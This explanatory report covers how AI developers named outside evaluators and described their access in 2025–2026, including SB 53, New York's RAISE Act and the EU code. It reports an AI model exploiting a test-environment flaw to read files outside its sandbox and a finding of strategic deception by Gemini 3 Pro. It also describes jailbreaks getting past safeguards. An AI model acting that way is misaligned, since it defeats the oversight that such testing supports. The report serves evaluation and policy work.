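# How AI Developers Named Outside Evaluators and Described Their Access, 2025–2026

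## Outside testers and the documents that report on them

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model, which risks it found and what it did to reduce them. Some developers call it a model card. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers hacking ability, help with dangerous weapons, the model's tendency to cheat on tasks and its possible welfare. The word "system" signals that the document covers more than the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, for instance, also discusses use policies, limits on access and monitoring for abuse.

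The developer writes the card, decides what goes into it and runs most of the tests it describes. Anthropic, for example, wrote that third parties with access before release had carried out the evaluations "in a few cases", and it labelled those cases.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) justifies outside testing by citing blind spots and the danger of "self-confirmation", in which a team that built a model and wants to ship it may be too quick to believe its own reassuring results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body that tests models, wants ministers to know what to expect from AI, and it can contribute national security expertise. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits UK AISI and its American counterpart with showing the company where its assumptions about threats needed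 more evidence. Developers also hope outside testing will earn the public's trust, but UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* judged the science too young for an independent test to certify any system as safe.

The name of a respected tester in a system card therefore tells readers little about how thorough the testing was. Details such as the time allowed matter more, because five days is enough for automated tests but not for full red-teaming by experts. UK AISI described a light tier of automated tests that takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard tier, which adds manual work, takes one to two weeks. The deepest tier can take several weeks because it includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials that measure how much the model helps human participants.

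Testers who work with OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. A tester that has published nothing about a model may therefore have found nothing, or may lack permission to publish. OpenAI offers all testers compensation, in money or in subsidised use of its models, though some decline it. The company says this compensation never depends on the results.

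Sometimes outsiders review a developer's tests rather than run their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big developers could repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. It changed the procedure after their comments and published which recommendations it had adopted. This kind of review is useful, but it checks the developer's reasoning, and readers can't tell from the term "external assessment" alone whether outsiders reviewed the tests or ran them.

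### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model it is finishing could help a criminal break into a company's computers. Training takes months, and the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, along the way. An outside tester who starts in March may have a checkpoint noticeably weaker than the model that goes on sale in May.

Suppose a tester asks a model for code that exploits a known flaw in a web server, and the model refuses. The refusal comes from the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop misuse. It isn't evidence that the model was unable to write the code. The tester therefore asks for a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. This version tries to write the exploit, but the code does not run. For GPT-5, OpenAI let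 testers in cybersecurity and biology use versions with and without its safety measures.

A single failure, or a low score from a short test, is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, by rewording the prompt, supplying tools or allowing repeated attempts. When our tester connects the model to a program that lets it run its own code and read the error messages, the exploit works on the seventh attempt. Repeated attempts also help in real tests. In a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave results for 40 public hacking challenges, each of which US AISI had run ten times. The model succeeded in 35% of attempts but solved 45% of the challenges at least once. UK AISI has said that it is a long way from being able to claim that it draws out as much ability as a determined attacker might.

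Finally, the tester returns to the version with safeguards and acts as an attacker trying to get the exploit, perhaps by posing as a security teacher or splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces. This is called red-teaming, and an input that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

Testers and developers use "red teaming" inconsistently. In 2023 OpenAI used it loosely for all its adversarial testing. OpenAI now uses it only for stress tests of safeguards, and uses "expert probing" for exercises in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it would help a novice. UK AISI applies "red teaming" to tests of ability as well as of safeguards. When a developer writes only that experts red-teamed a model, readers can't tell which of these they tested.

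### Who the testers are

UK AISI is part of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests AI models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, the ability to act without supervision, and effects on society such as manipulation. It also tests the strength of their safeguards.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and focuses on national security. NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The office has since been renamed again, and an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center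 for AI safety* (2026), calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Earlier documents use the name CAISI for the same office. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's, and it has no permanent director. It has also stopped publishing its research, so readers depend more on what developers choose to say about its tests.

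METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and is best known for measuring how long a task an agent can complete. Donors fund it. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI listed SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the outside evaluations for GPT-5.

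Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It operated under a nonprofit sponsor until early 2026, so older descriptions of it will mislead. Apollo Research (2026) then announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its legal form. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. Apollo is also building a monitoring product for AI coding agents and is giving priority to companies at the forefront of developing or using such agents, so its customers may come to include firms whose models it evaluates. As a counterweight, it has reserved one board seat for a director independent of the company and its funders, and will reserve a second if the board grows.

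Apollo also wants to change outside testing. *About Apollo* describes a 2026 pilot in which six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI for four months and will write two public reports. Apollo argued in September 2026 that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an obvious interest in that conclusion because it offers embedded testing. But the point about timing is still sound, because a problem that arises during training can do harm before any final version exists.

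Irregular was founded as a company in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Older system cards use that name. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes the company's controlled simulations, which test how far someone could misuse a model in cyber operations.

Developers also hire people to attack their models. Some are individual specialists paid by the hour, and others work for security companies such as Gray Swan, which looks for jailbreaks and ways to hijack AI agents. An investor's staff may also test a model. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, had its AI red team examine GPT-5. Such a team is legally separate from the developer, but its employer profits if the model sells.

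### From GPT-4 to the joint government tests

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month. It engaged more than 50, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, and acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team* in the Financial Times, and reported that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months and that most interviewees earned about $100 an hour. A chemist got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon, and OpenAI acted on the finding before launch.

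One organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), did something closer to a modern evaluation. ARC, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and acquire resources without help. The early versions it tested could not. ARC was unable to fine-tune them (train them further for the task) and never had the final model. OpenAI said the final model was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, both relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI reported all this in the card and added that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

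The exercises grew larger, and for the *GPT-4o System Card* OpenAI drew on more than 100 red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and used snapshots from different stages of training between March and June 2024. The cards had also begun to mention government testers. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's mid-2024 model card, in which the company wrote that UK AISI had tested "a near-final model" and that METR had made an initial exploration. The post also makes a reasonable guess that UK AISI's access was shallow, on the grounds that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access.

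In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models and published the results themselves. The first was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The model solved 32.5% of the 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. Publicly available jailbreaks got past its safeguards in most of the American tests. The British testers, who also had jailbreaks of their own, could routinely circumvent the safeguards. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings.

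The o1 test followed in December and did not cover safeguards, perhaps because the version the institutes received did not yet have all the protections planned for release. That version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes say they adjusted their prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, and warn that a version better at using tools might have scored higher.

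NIST's summaries give no number of days for either test, only a "limited period" of access. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that, given the limited testing period, users would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance and bypass its safeguards. They also asked readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or unsafe to release.

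Even these careful documents contain errors. The Claude report lists the model's release date as October 22 in one place and October 10 in another. On hacking tasks at what UK AISI calls apprentice level, NIST puts o1 at 36% in its summary, while US AISI and UK AISI put it at 46% in the full report. Both documents list the best comparison model at 46%, so o1 is 10 percentage points behind it in the summary but level with it in the full report.

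### What to look for

Seven fields cover most of what a reader needs to weigh an outside test, but developers often fill in only some of them. It is safest to record a missing field as "not stated", since a developer that does not mention deep access may still have given it.

| Field | What the reader wants to know |
|---|---|
| Name | Which organisation or people did the testing, or whether the developer wrote only "external experts" |
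| Status | Whether the tester was a government body, nonprofit, company or individual contractor at the time of the test |
| Dates | When access began and ended, and when the developer released the model |
| Version | Which checkpoint the tester had, and how it differed from the released model |
| Access | Whether the tester saw only the model's answers or also its reasoning or internals, and whether a helpful-only version was available |
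| Independence | Who paid, who chose the tests, and who could edit or block the published account |
| Stated limits | What the testers themselves said they could not establish |

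## What laws and codes require developers to say about outside testing

Until 2026, no American law on the most advanced AI models, known as frontier AI, required developers to mention outside testers. California now requires its largest developers to write something about them, and a nearly identical requirement takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027. The federal government's testing framework is voluntary and unpublished. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have promised a much fuller account, but most of it goes to a regulator. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the public who tested its model, for how long, or which version they had.

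### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Under the act, a developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report can be part of a system card, so that is the first place to look for it.

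The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the report to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The clause doesn't specify what they were involved in, but it comes straight after two lines about assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, so it presumably refers to those assessments. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The clause would therefore not cover an outside test of a model's political bias.

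The clause binds few companies, according to the archive copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only a "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to report on evaluators. A smaller developer with an equally powerful model must publish the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but does not have to mention testing.

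The act does not define "third-party evaluator". UK AISI would surely qualify, and a chemist paid by the hour or the red team of a company with a large stake in the developer might too. The act also does not require developers to disclose the evaluator's name, the dates of access, the checkpoint, the kind of access or the source of funding. It does require them to disclose the model's release date, which gives readers one end of the timeline.

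Neither giving a model to an outside tester nor using it only inside the company counts as releasing it, so neither brings the report's deadline forward. For internal use, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before the public has any right to learn whether an outsider had tested it.

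Other parts of the act give the clause a little more force. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. It could presumably write that it uses none, but it must follow its own framework, so a developer that promises outside testing there and then skips it has broken the law. The framework is worth reading alongside the system card because it may contain a promise specific enough to check.

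The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might violate this rule by calling a three-day automated test an extensive external review, but probably not by writing only that "external experts tested the model." A developer that cuts something from a required document, for instance to protect a trade secret, must describe and justify the cut and keep the full text for five years. This requirement does little to reveal testers' names or dates, because the developer never had to include them and so has nothing to redact.

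California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets only the state's Attorney General sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies with revenue above $500 million.

The clause requires little, even though the legislature wrote in its findings that not all developers report consistently and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the late start was meant to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The legislature dropped the audit before passing the act. This was a limited loss for readers of system cards, because the auditor would have checked whether the developer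 followed its own safety protocol rather than testing the model, and would have sent the Attorney General a summary that was exempt from public records requests.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that she signed the amendments, which bring the act into line with California's law, on March 27, 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's clause on third-party evaluators word for word and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it does not govern the system cards developers published in 2025 and 2026.

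New York requires the safety framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles third-party assessment, while California requires only a description of its approach. New York's penalties also differ, reaching up to $3 million for a second violation. Its rulemaking power could matter most for outside testing. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would serve safety and transparency. The office could perhaps require testers' names and dates without another statute.

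As in California, the final version of New York's RAISE Act omits an audit requirement that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on July 29, 2026 and referred to committee, would restore it. Every large developer would have to engage a "third party verifier" each year and give it unredacted versions of its published safety documents. Neither could hold a financial stake in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing its report. From 2029, developers could use only verifiers accredited by the state.

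The bill shows how specific a legislature can be about independence and access. Like California's abandoned audit, though, it concerns whether a developer followed its framework, so a verifier could do the whole job without testing a model.

### When the EU code expects an outside evaluation

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and warned that hundreds of models might soon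 exceed the threshold.

*European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the final code also kept outside evaluation, despite earlier discussions about removing it. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to their own tests, as part of the full risk assessment before it goes on the market. The chapter ties this duty to "the systemic risk" in question and specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. On a natural reading, a developer whose only outside tester looked at cyber offence has not met the requirement for harmful manipulation.

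The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed or already on the market when the code came out. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and must not introduce materially different ways for things to go wrong. A developer releasing its most capable model yet will struggle to use this exception, but it could apply to a smaller, cheaper version of that model.

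The second exception covers a developer that looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. It must have searched early, and the code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. How often developers use this exception will depend on how strictly they read "qualified". To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, proper information security, and a willingness to protect commercial secrets if they see any.

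Outside evaluators must also be independent. The code defines this as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. The definition leaves room for argument about paid testers. A large firm that earns a small share of its income from one developer is probably not dependent on it, but a small nonprofit that could not run its tests without free model access might be.

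### The 20 business days, and "adequate" access

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the developer's own evaluation teams, including enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The code states that a period of at least 20 business days "is appropriate for most systemic risks ...".

The 20-day figure is an example, so it does not guarantee every tester 20 days, and "most" leaves room for shorter tests of simple or familiar kinds. The figure also includes preparation and analysis. A tester that spent a week adapting its tasks beforehand and a week analysing results afterwards might have used the model itself for only ten days and still fit the description. The figure is unrelated to the public call for evaluators, which is the same length. Still, 20 days is longer than the one to two weeks of UK AISI's standard tier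 of testing, and a developer that allowed five days for a new and difficult kind of evaluation would need to explain why.

The code is less definite about access. Evaluators must get "adequate" access, a word the glossary doesn't define. The code lists what this can include "as appropriate", such as the model's written reasoning, its internal activations, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The glossary defines "appropriate" roughly as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but this leaves open what access is suitable and necessary. A developer that offered only ordinary prompts and answers could argue that this was adequate for the test in question, and if an evaluator disagreed, nothing in the code would settle the dispute.

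A firmer protection bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. Without this protection, a developer could learn the questions and train later models to do well on them.

### What the regulator reads and what the public reads

A developer that signs the code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the access and other resources that outside evaluators received, unless the developer arranges for the evaluators to give the AI Office this information directly. The developer must include any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The developer also explains why it chose those evaluators and how, if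 at all, their input affected the decision to release the model. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify that under one of the two exceptions.

No provision explicitly requires developers to name an evaluator or give a start date, but they would find it hard to explain their choice of evaluator without naming it, or to describe the resources they provided without mentioning time. They are more likely to leave out payment, because the explanation of their choice has to cover only expertise, security and confidentiality.

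The AI Office should have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version first. The interim version must cover whether evaluators influenced the release decision, but it can omit the description of their access, so for up to three weeks after release the AI Office may not know what the evaluators were able to see.

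The public is entitled to much less. Developers publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safety and security measures, but it doesn't have to cover outside evaluators. California's eight words on outside evaluators apply to a public document, so Californian readers have a firmer right to this information than European readers do.

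The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, wrote in its July 2025 *Overview of the Code of Practice* that the Commission would begin enforcement on August 2, 2026. The Commission could act from that date, but this does not show that it has examined any developer's account of its testers. Because the code is voluntary, the Commission enforces the legal obligations in the AI Act itself. A poor description of a tester's access would presumably matter as a sign that the developer had not complied with the Act.

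### One release under three sets of rules

Imagine that a large developer gave its new model to two outside groups. A security company had a helpful-only version for ten business days, without seeing the model's reasoning. A biosecurity nonprofit had a nearly finished version for five. To satisfy SB 53, the developer might write:

> Third-party evaluators carried out some of our catastrophic risk assessments.

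This is arguably enough. An attorney general could object that "some" hardly summarises an extent, but the sentence is true, addresses the right subject and gives a rough idea of quantity. A developer that used no testers would have to be clearer, for example by writing "No third-party evaluators were involved", which leaves no questions about who, when or how.

In its Model Report to the AI Office, the same developer would have to add:

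- what each group could use and see, including that the security company had the helpful-only version but not the reasoning;
- the time, computing budget and technical support that each group received;
- why it chose these two groups;
- any report that either group had made available;
- how the relevant evaluations were run and scored, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
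- whether the findings changed anything about the release.

The developer would also have reason to explain why ten days and five days were enough, given the code's example of 20.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's access, time and independence. SB 53 sets no such minimums, but a developer that followed AEF-1 could tell readers that both tests had met them. The independence condition would probably add most to the EU report, where the developer need not state who paid. Readers would still learn less from a statement that a test met the minimums than from specific facts, such as that the security company had ten days.

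### Whether the law should prescribe the fields

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, SB 53 risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases. It quoted the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which used the tobacco industry to show how companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available. This supports having outsiders check developers' claims. A list of mandatory fields would only partly meet that need, but it would be easy to add. If a card had to state who tested a model and when, anyone could ask the tester whether the account was right, which isn't possible when the card says only "some third-party evaluators."

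Developers prefer flexible rules. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure and fit for purpose. Companies stand to benefit from flexibility, but public bodies share some of their concerns. UK AISI has listed how flexible report templates should be as an open question, since evaluations vary widely, and has noted that openness about methods could help others reproduce a harmful capability. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency, with exceptions. According to UK AISI's summary, it would withhold details such as biological and cyber test data and successful jailbreaks, to prevent misuse and keep test questions out of training data. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also calls for evaluators to state a test's purpose and the kind of user it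 was meant to represent, which none of the seven fields listed earlier fully captures.

Most of the security argument concerns the contents of tests. It is a good reason to withhold the prompts that got a model to explain how to grow a virus, but it does little to justify hiding that a nonprofit had the model from March 3 to March 21. Commercial confidentiality is a more serious objection to describing the version tested, because explaining how a checkpoint differed from the released model might reveal something about how the company trains its models. But the developer could still state whether the tester had the released version or an earlier one.

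The better argument for flexibility is that testing methods change. Apollo's embedded pilot at OpenAI has no single checkpoint to name, and a form designed in 2024 would have fitted it badly. A fixed minimum can also do harm if developers start to treat it as the normal amount. A rule that every test must last 20 days would waste evaluators' time on automated tests that need only a few days. But these objections apply to rules about how outsiders test. A rule requiring developers to state how long a test lasted, with space to explain an unusual arrangement, would not restrict testing methods.

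## Finding out who tested the model

No law requires developers to tell the public who tested their models, so readers usually have to collect the names from several documents. Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro included outside testers' findings on every risk it assessed, but didn't name the testers beside their findings. The company's launch post for the model named four organisations but gave no findings, so even someone who reads both documents can't be sure which organisation found what.

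### Where to look

The system card is the place to start. Some cards have a section on external testing, but developers also mention testers in the sections on particular risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes UK AISI's work in two places some sixty pages apart, judging by the page references in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). UK AISI tested both the model's hacking ability and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, so a reader who found only one passage could miss one of these evaluations.

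Searching the file is quicker than reading it, but a search for a tester's current name can miss mentions under an older name. OpenAI credited Pattern Labs with testing GPT-5's hacking ability, and credited the same company under its newer name, Irregular, with testing GPT-5.5's. Searching for "external", "third party" and "partner" can also turn up testers that the developer didn't name.

In the launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google wrote that "bodies like the UK AISI" had early access to the model, and it credited Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more" with independent assessments. The words "like" and "and more" suggest that the list is incomplete. Google wrote only that UK AISI had access, which doesn't establish that UK AISI gave the company an assessment. In a December post, Google DeepMind (2025) repeated the other three names, again followed by "and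 more".

A tester's website may have results that the card leaves out. METR published its full report on GPT-5, and OpenAI has also pointed to independent publications by UK AISI and SecureBio. These publications are valuable because the developer didn't write them, even where it had to approve them.

Finally, developers sometimes answer questions from outsiders. The Future of Life Institute asks them in a survey to name their testers and publishes their answers.

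### Four kinds of naming

Disclosures are most useful when a developer names a tester and reports its results, but the reported results can contain very little detail. In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was still well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research. It added that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion", but did not say in that sentence what METR measured.

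Sometimes a developer names a tester but doesn't give its results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave some of the testing by CAISI and UK AISI as an example. In other cases it isn't clear that the named organisation ran a test of its own. Meta listed Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design when asked who had tested its Muse Spark model. But it described their work as biosecurity "engagements", which included threat modelling and help with interpreting results. Some of that sounds like advice on Meta's own tests.

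OpenAI's answer about GPT-5.5 is easier to misread. It first lists METR among the independent labs that OpenAI has worked with to check its findings on key risks. Further down, OpenAI explains that METR had early access but chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, because METR was short of capacity and already had a longer-term pilot under way with OpenAI. Anyone who copied the names from the top of the answer would have wrongly recorded METR as having tested the model.

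A developer can also describe a test without naming the tester. In its risk sections, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the outside testers only "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell how many there were. The report still gives fairly detailed findings. One test of harmful manipulation used about 75,000 prompts and produced few overtly harmful answers. Another found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts judged this propensity very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation.

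This is more than Anthropic's sentence about METR provides, but a reader has nobody to ask what the "limited circumstances" were. Apollo probably ran this test, since it specialises in tests of deception and appears in the launch post, but a reader should record that as a guess. Google does name Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a trial of whether AI models help novices with physical laboratory work. But the Gemini model in that trial was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this doesn't help identify who tested Gemini 3 Pro.

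Other developers also leave out evaluators' names. Anthropic reported that "a partner" saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment.

In the remaining case, the developer mentions no outside testing. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of any for the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral models it examined in 2026.

### The Future of Life Institute's indicator and survey

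The Future of Life Institute grades leading AI developers on safety about twice a year. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. One of its 37 indicators measures whether independent experts had meaningful access to test the model before release, based on the testers' affiliation, their access, and their freedom to choose methods and publish results. A separate indicator covers outside reviews of the developer's own evaluations, and the institute found no mention of such reviews for any of the nine companies' models.

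The expert reviewers give each company one grade for risk assessment, which covers six indicators, so outside testing has no grade of its own. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+. The institute says that OpenAI leads in this area, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". The evidence the institute collected is more useful than the grade for identifying testers.

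Much of that evidence comes from the survey, which five of the nine companies answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The first question on outside testing asks whether the company commissioned independent organisations to test the model before release for the dangers the company had prioritised. A company can tick "no", or "yes" and list the organisations and the risks they covered. Further questions cover the testers' independence, how much time they had, what they could use and what they could publish.

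The survey has no box for declining to name testers, but a company can decline in the text field. Z.ai did so in the July 2025 edition, under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. It ticked "yes" but told the Future of Life Institute that it preferred not to disclose the organisations' identities. It also wrote that it "intend[s] to share" its model with them, which suggests that the tests had not yet happened, yet it gave the longest access that any tester had received as "more than three weeks". Because these answers seem to conflict, the "yes" is poor evidence of a completed test.

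A "no" also needs careful reading because the question covers only independent tests that the developer commissioned for the dangers it had prioritised. A developer could truthfully answer "no" if a government body had tested the model on its own initiative, or if a contractor had checked it only for offensive language.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. It also condenses their answers, sometimes leaving out evaluators' names. Its summary for GPT-5.5 mentions "external red-teamers", while OpenAI's full answer says that Gray Swan and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, searched for jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests. The summary for Claude Opus 4.7 is fuller than Anthropic's answer, which mentions only UK AISI's hacking tests and refers readers to the system card for more. The institute added the alignment tests from that card.

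The printed survey also contains mistakes. Its introduction to the questions on outside testing lists older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the companies answered about newer ones. In OpenAI's column, one answer about the released version discusses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers should therefore check which model an answer concerns before relying on it.

### Six developers compared

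The table compares the models that the Future of Life Institute examined in its winter 2025 edition with those in its summer 2026 edition. It also includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released between the two Gemini models in those editions.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: named nine testers and what each covered | GPT-5.5: named seven testers, plus METR, which had access but did not evaluate the model directly |
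| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: named UK AISI and Apollo and summarised their findings | Claude Opus 4.7: named UK AISI and summarised its findings |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: described testers without naming them | Gemini 3 Pro: named four organisations in the launch post and reported findings without names. Gemini 3.1 Pro: named three testers in the survey |
| Meta | Llama 4: no mention found | Muse Spark: named eight organisations, some of which may have been advisers |
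| xAI | Grok 4: reported outside testing in the survey without naming testers | Grok 4.1: no testers specified in the card, and no survey response |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: named one state-run tester in the survey | GLM-5: answered that it had commissioned no such testing |

OpenAI's GPT-5 list is the longest. It shows who tested what, so readers who doubt OpenAI's account know whom to ask. SecureBio tested biological risks, Pattern Labs tested hacking, and METR tested whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself without permission or sabotage work. Apollo looked for deception, while Gray Swan and FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI examined both dangerous abilities and safeguards, and Microsoft's red team covered severe risks and everyday harms.

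A shorter list may still describe good testing, but it helps to check which subjects it leaves out. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Future of Life Institute recorded two outside testers, UK AISI and Apollo. Both looked at misalignment, so the recorded outside testing didn't check Anthropic's findings about biological weapons or hacking.

Readers who know where to look can now find the names of some of Google's outside testers, but they still can't connect a finding with the organisation that made it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites Google DeepMind as a company that often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors. This is true of its reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but the Gemini 3 launch post, published before the paper, named four organisations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google told the Future of Life Institute that its testers included Apollo,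 Dreadnode and Vaultis, and listed four areas of risk without saying who tested which.

xAI answered the July 2025 survey by saying that it had commissioned no outside testing. In the next edition it reported outside testing of Grok 4 but didn't name the testers. It then failed to submit a response for summer 2026, so readers know less about the testing of Grok 4.1 than about that of Grok 4.

Z.ai's answers have varied just as much. After declining to name anyone in July 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had tested GLM-4.6 for "general safety issues". The academy is subordinate to a government ministry, and "general safety issues" is too vague to show what was tested. Z.ai then said that it had commissioned no such testing for GLM-5. The lack of testing is disappointing, but admitting it is better disclosure than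 xAI's silence because it answers the question.

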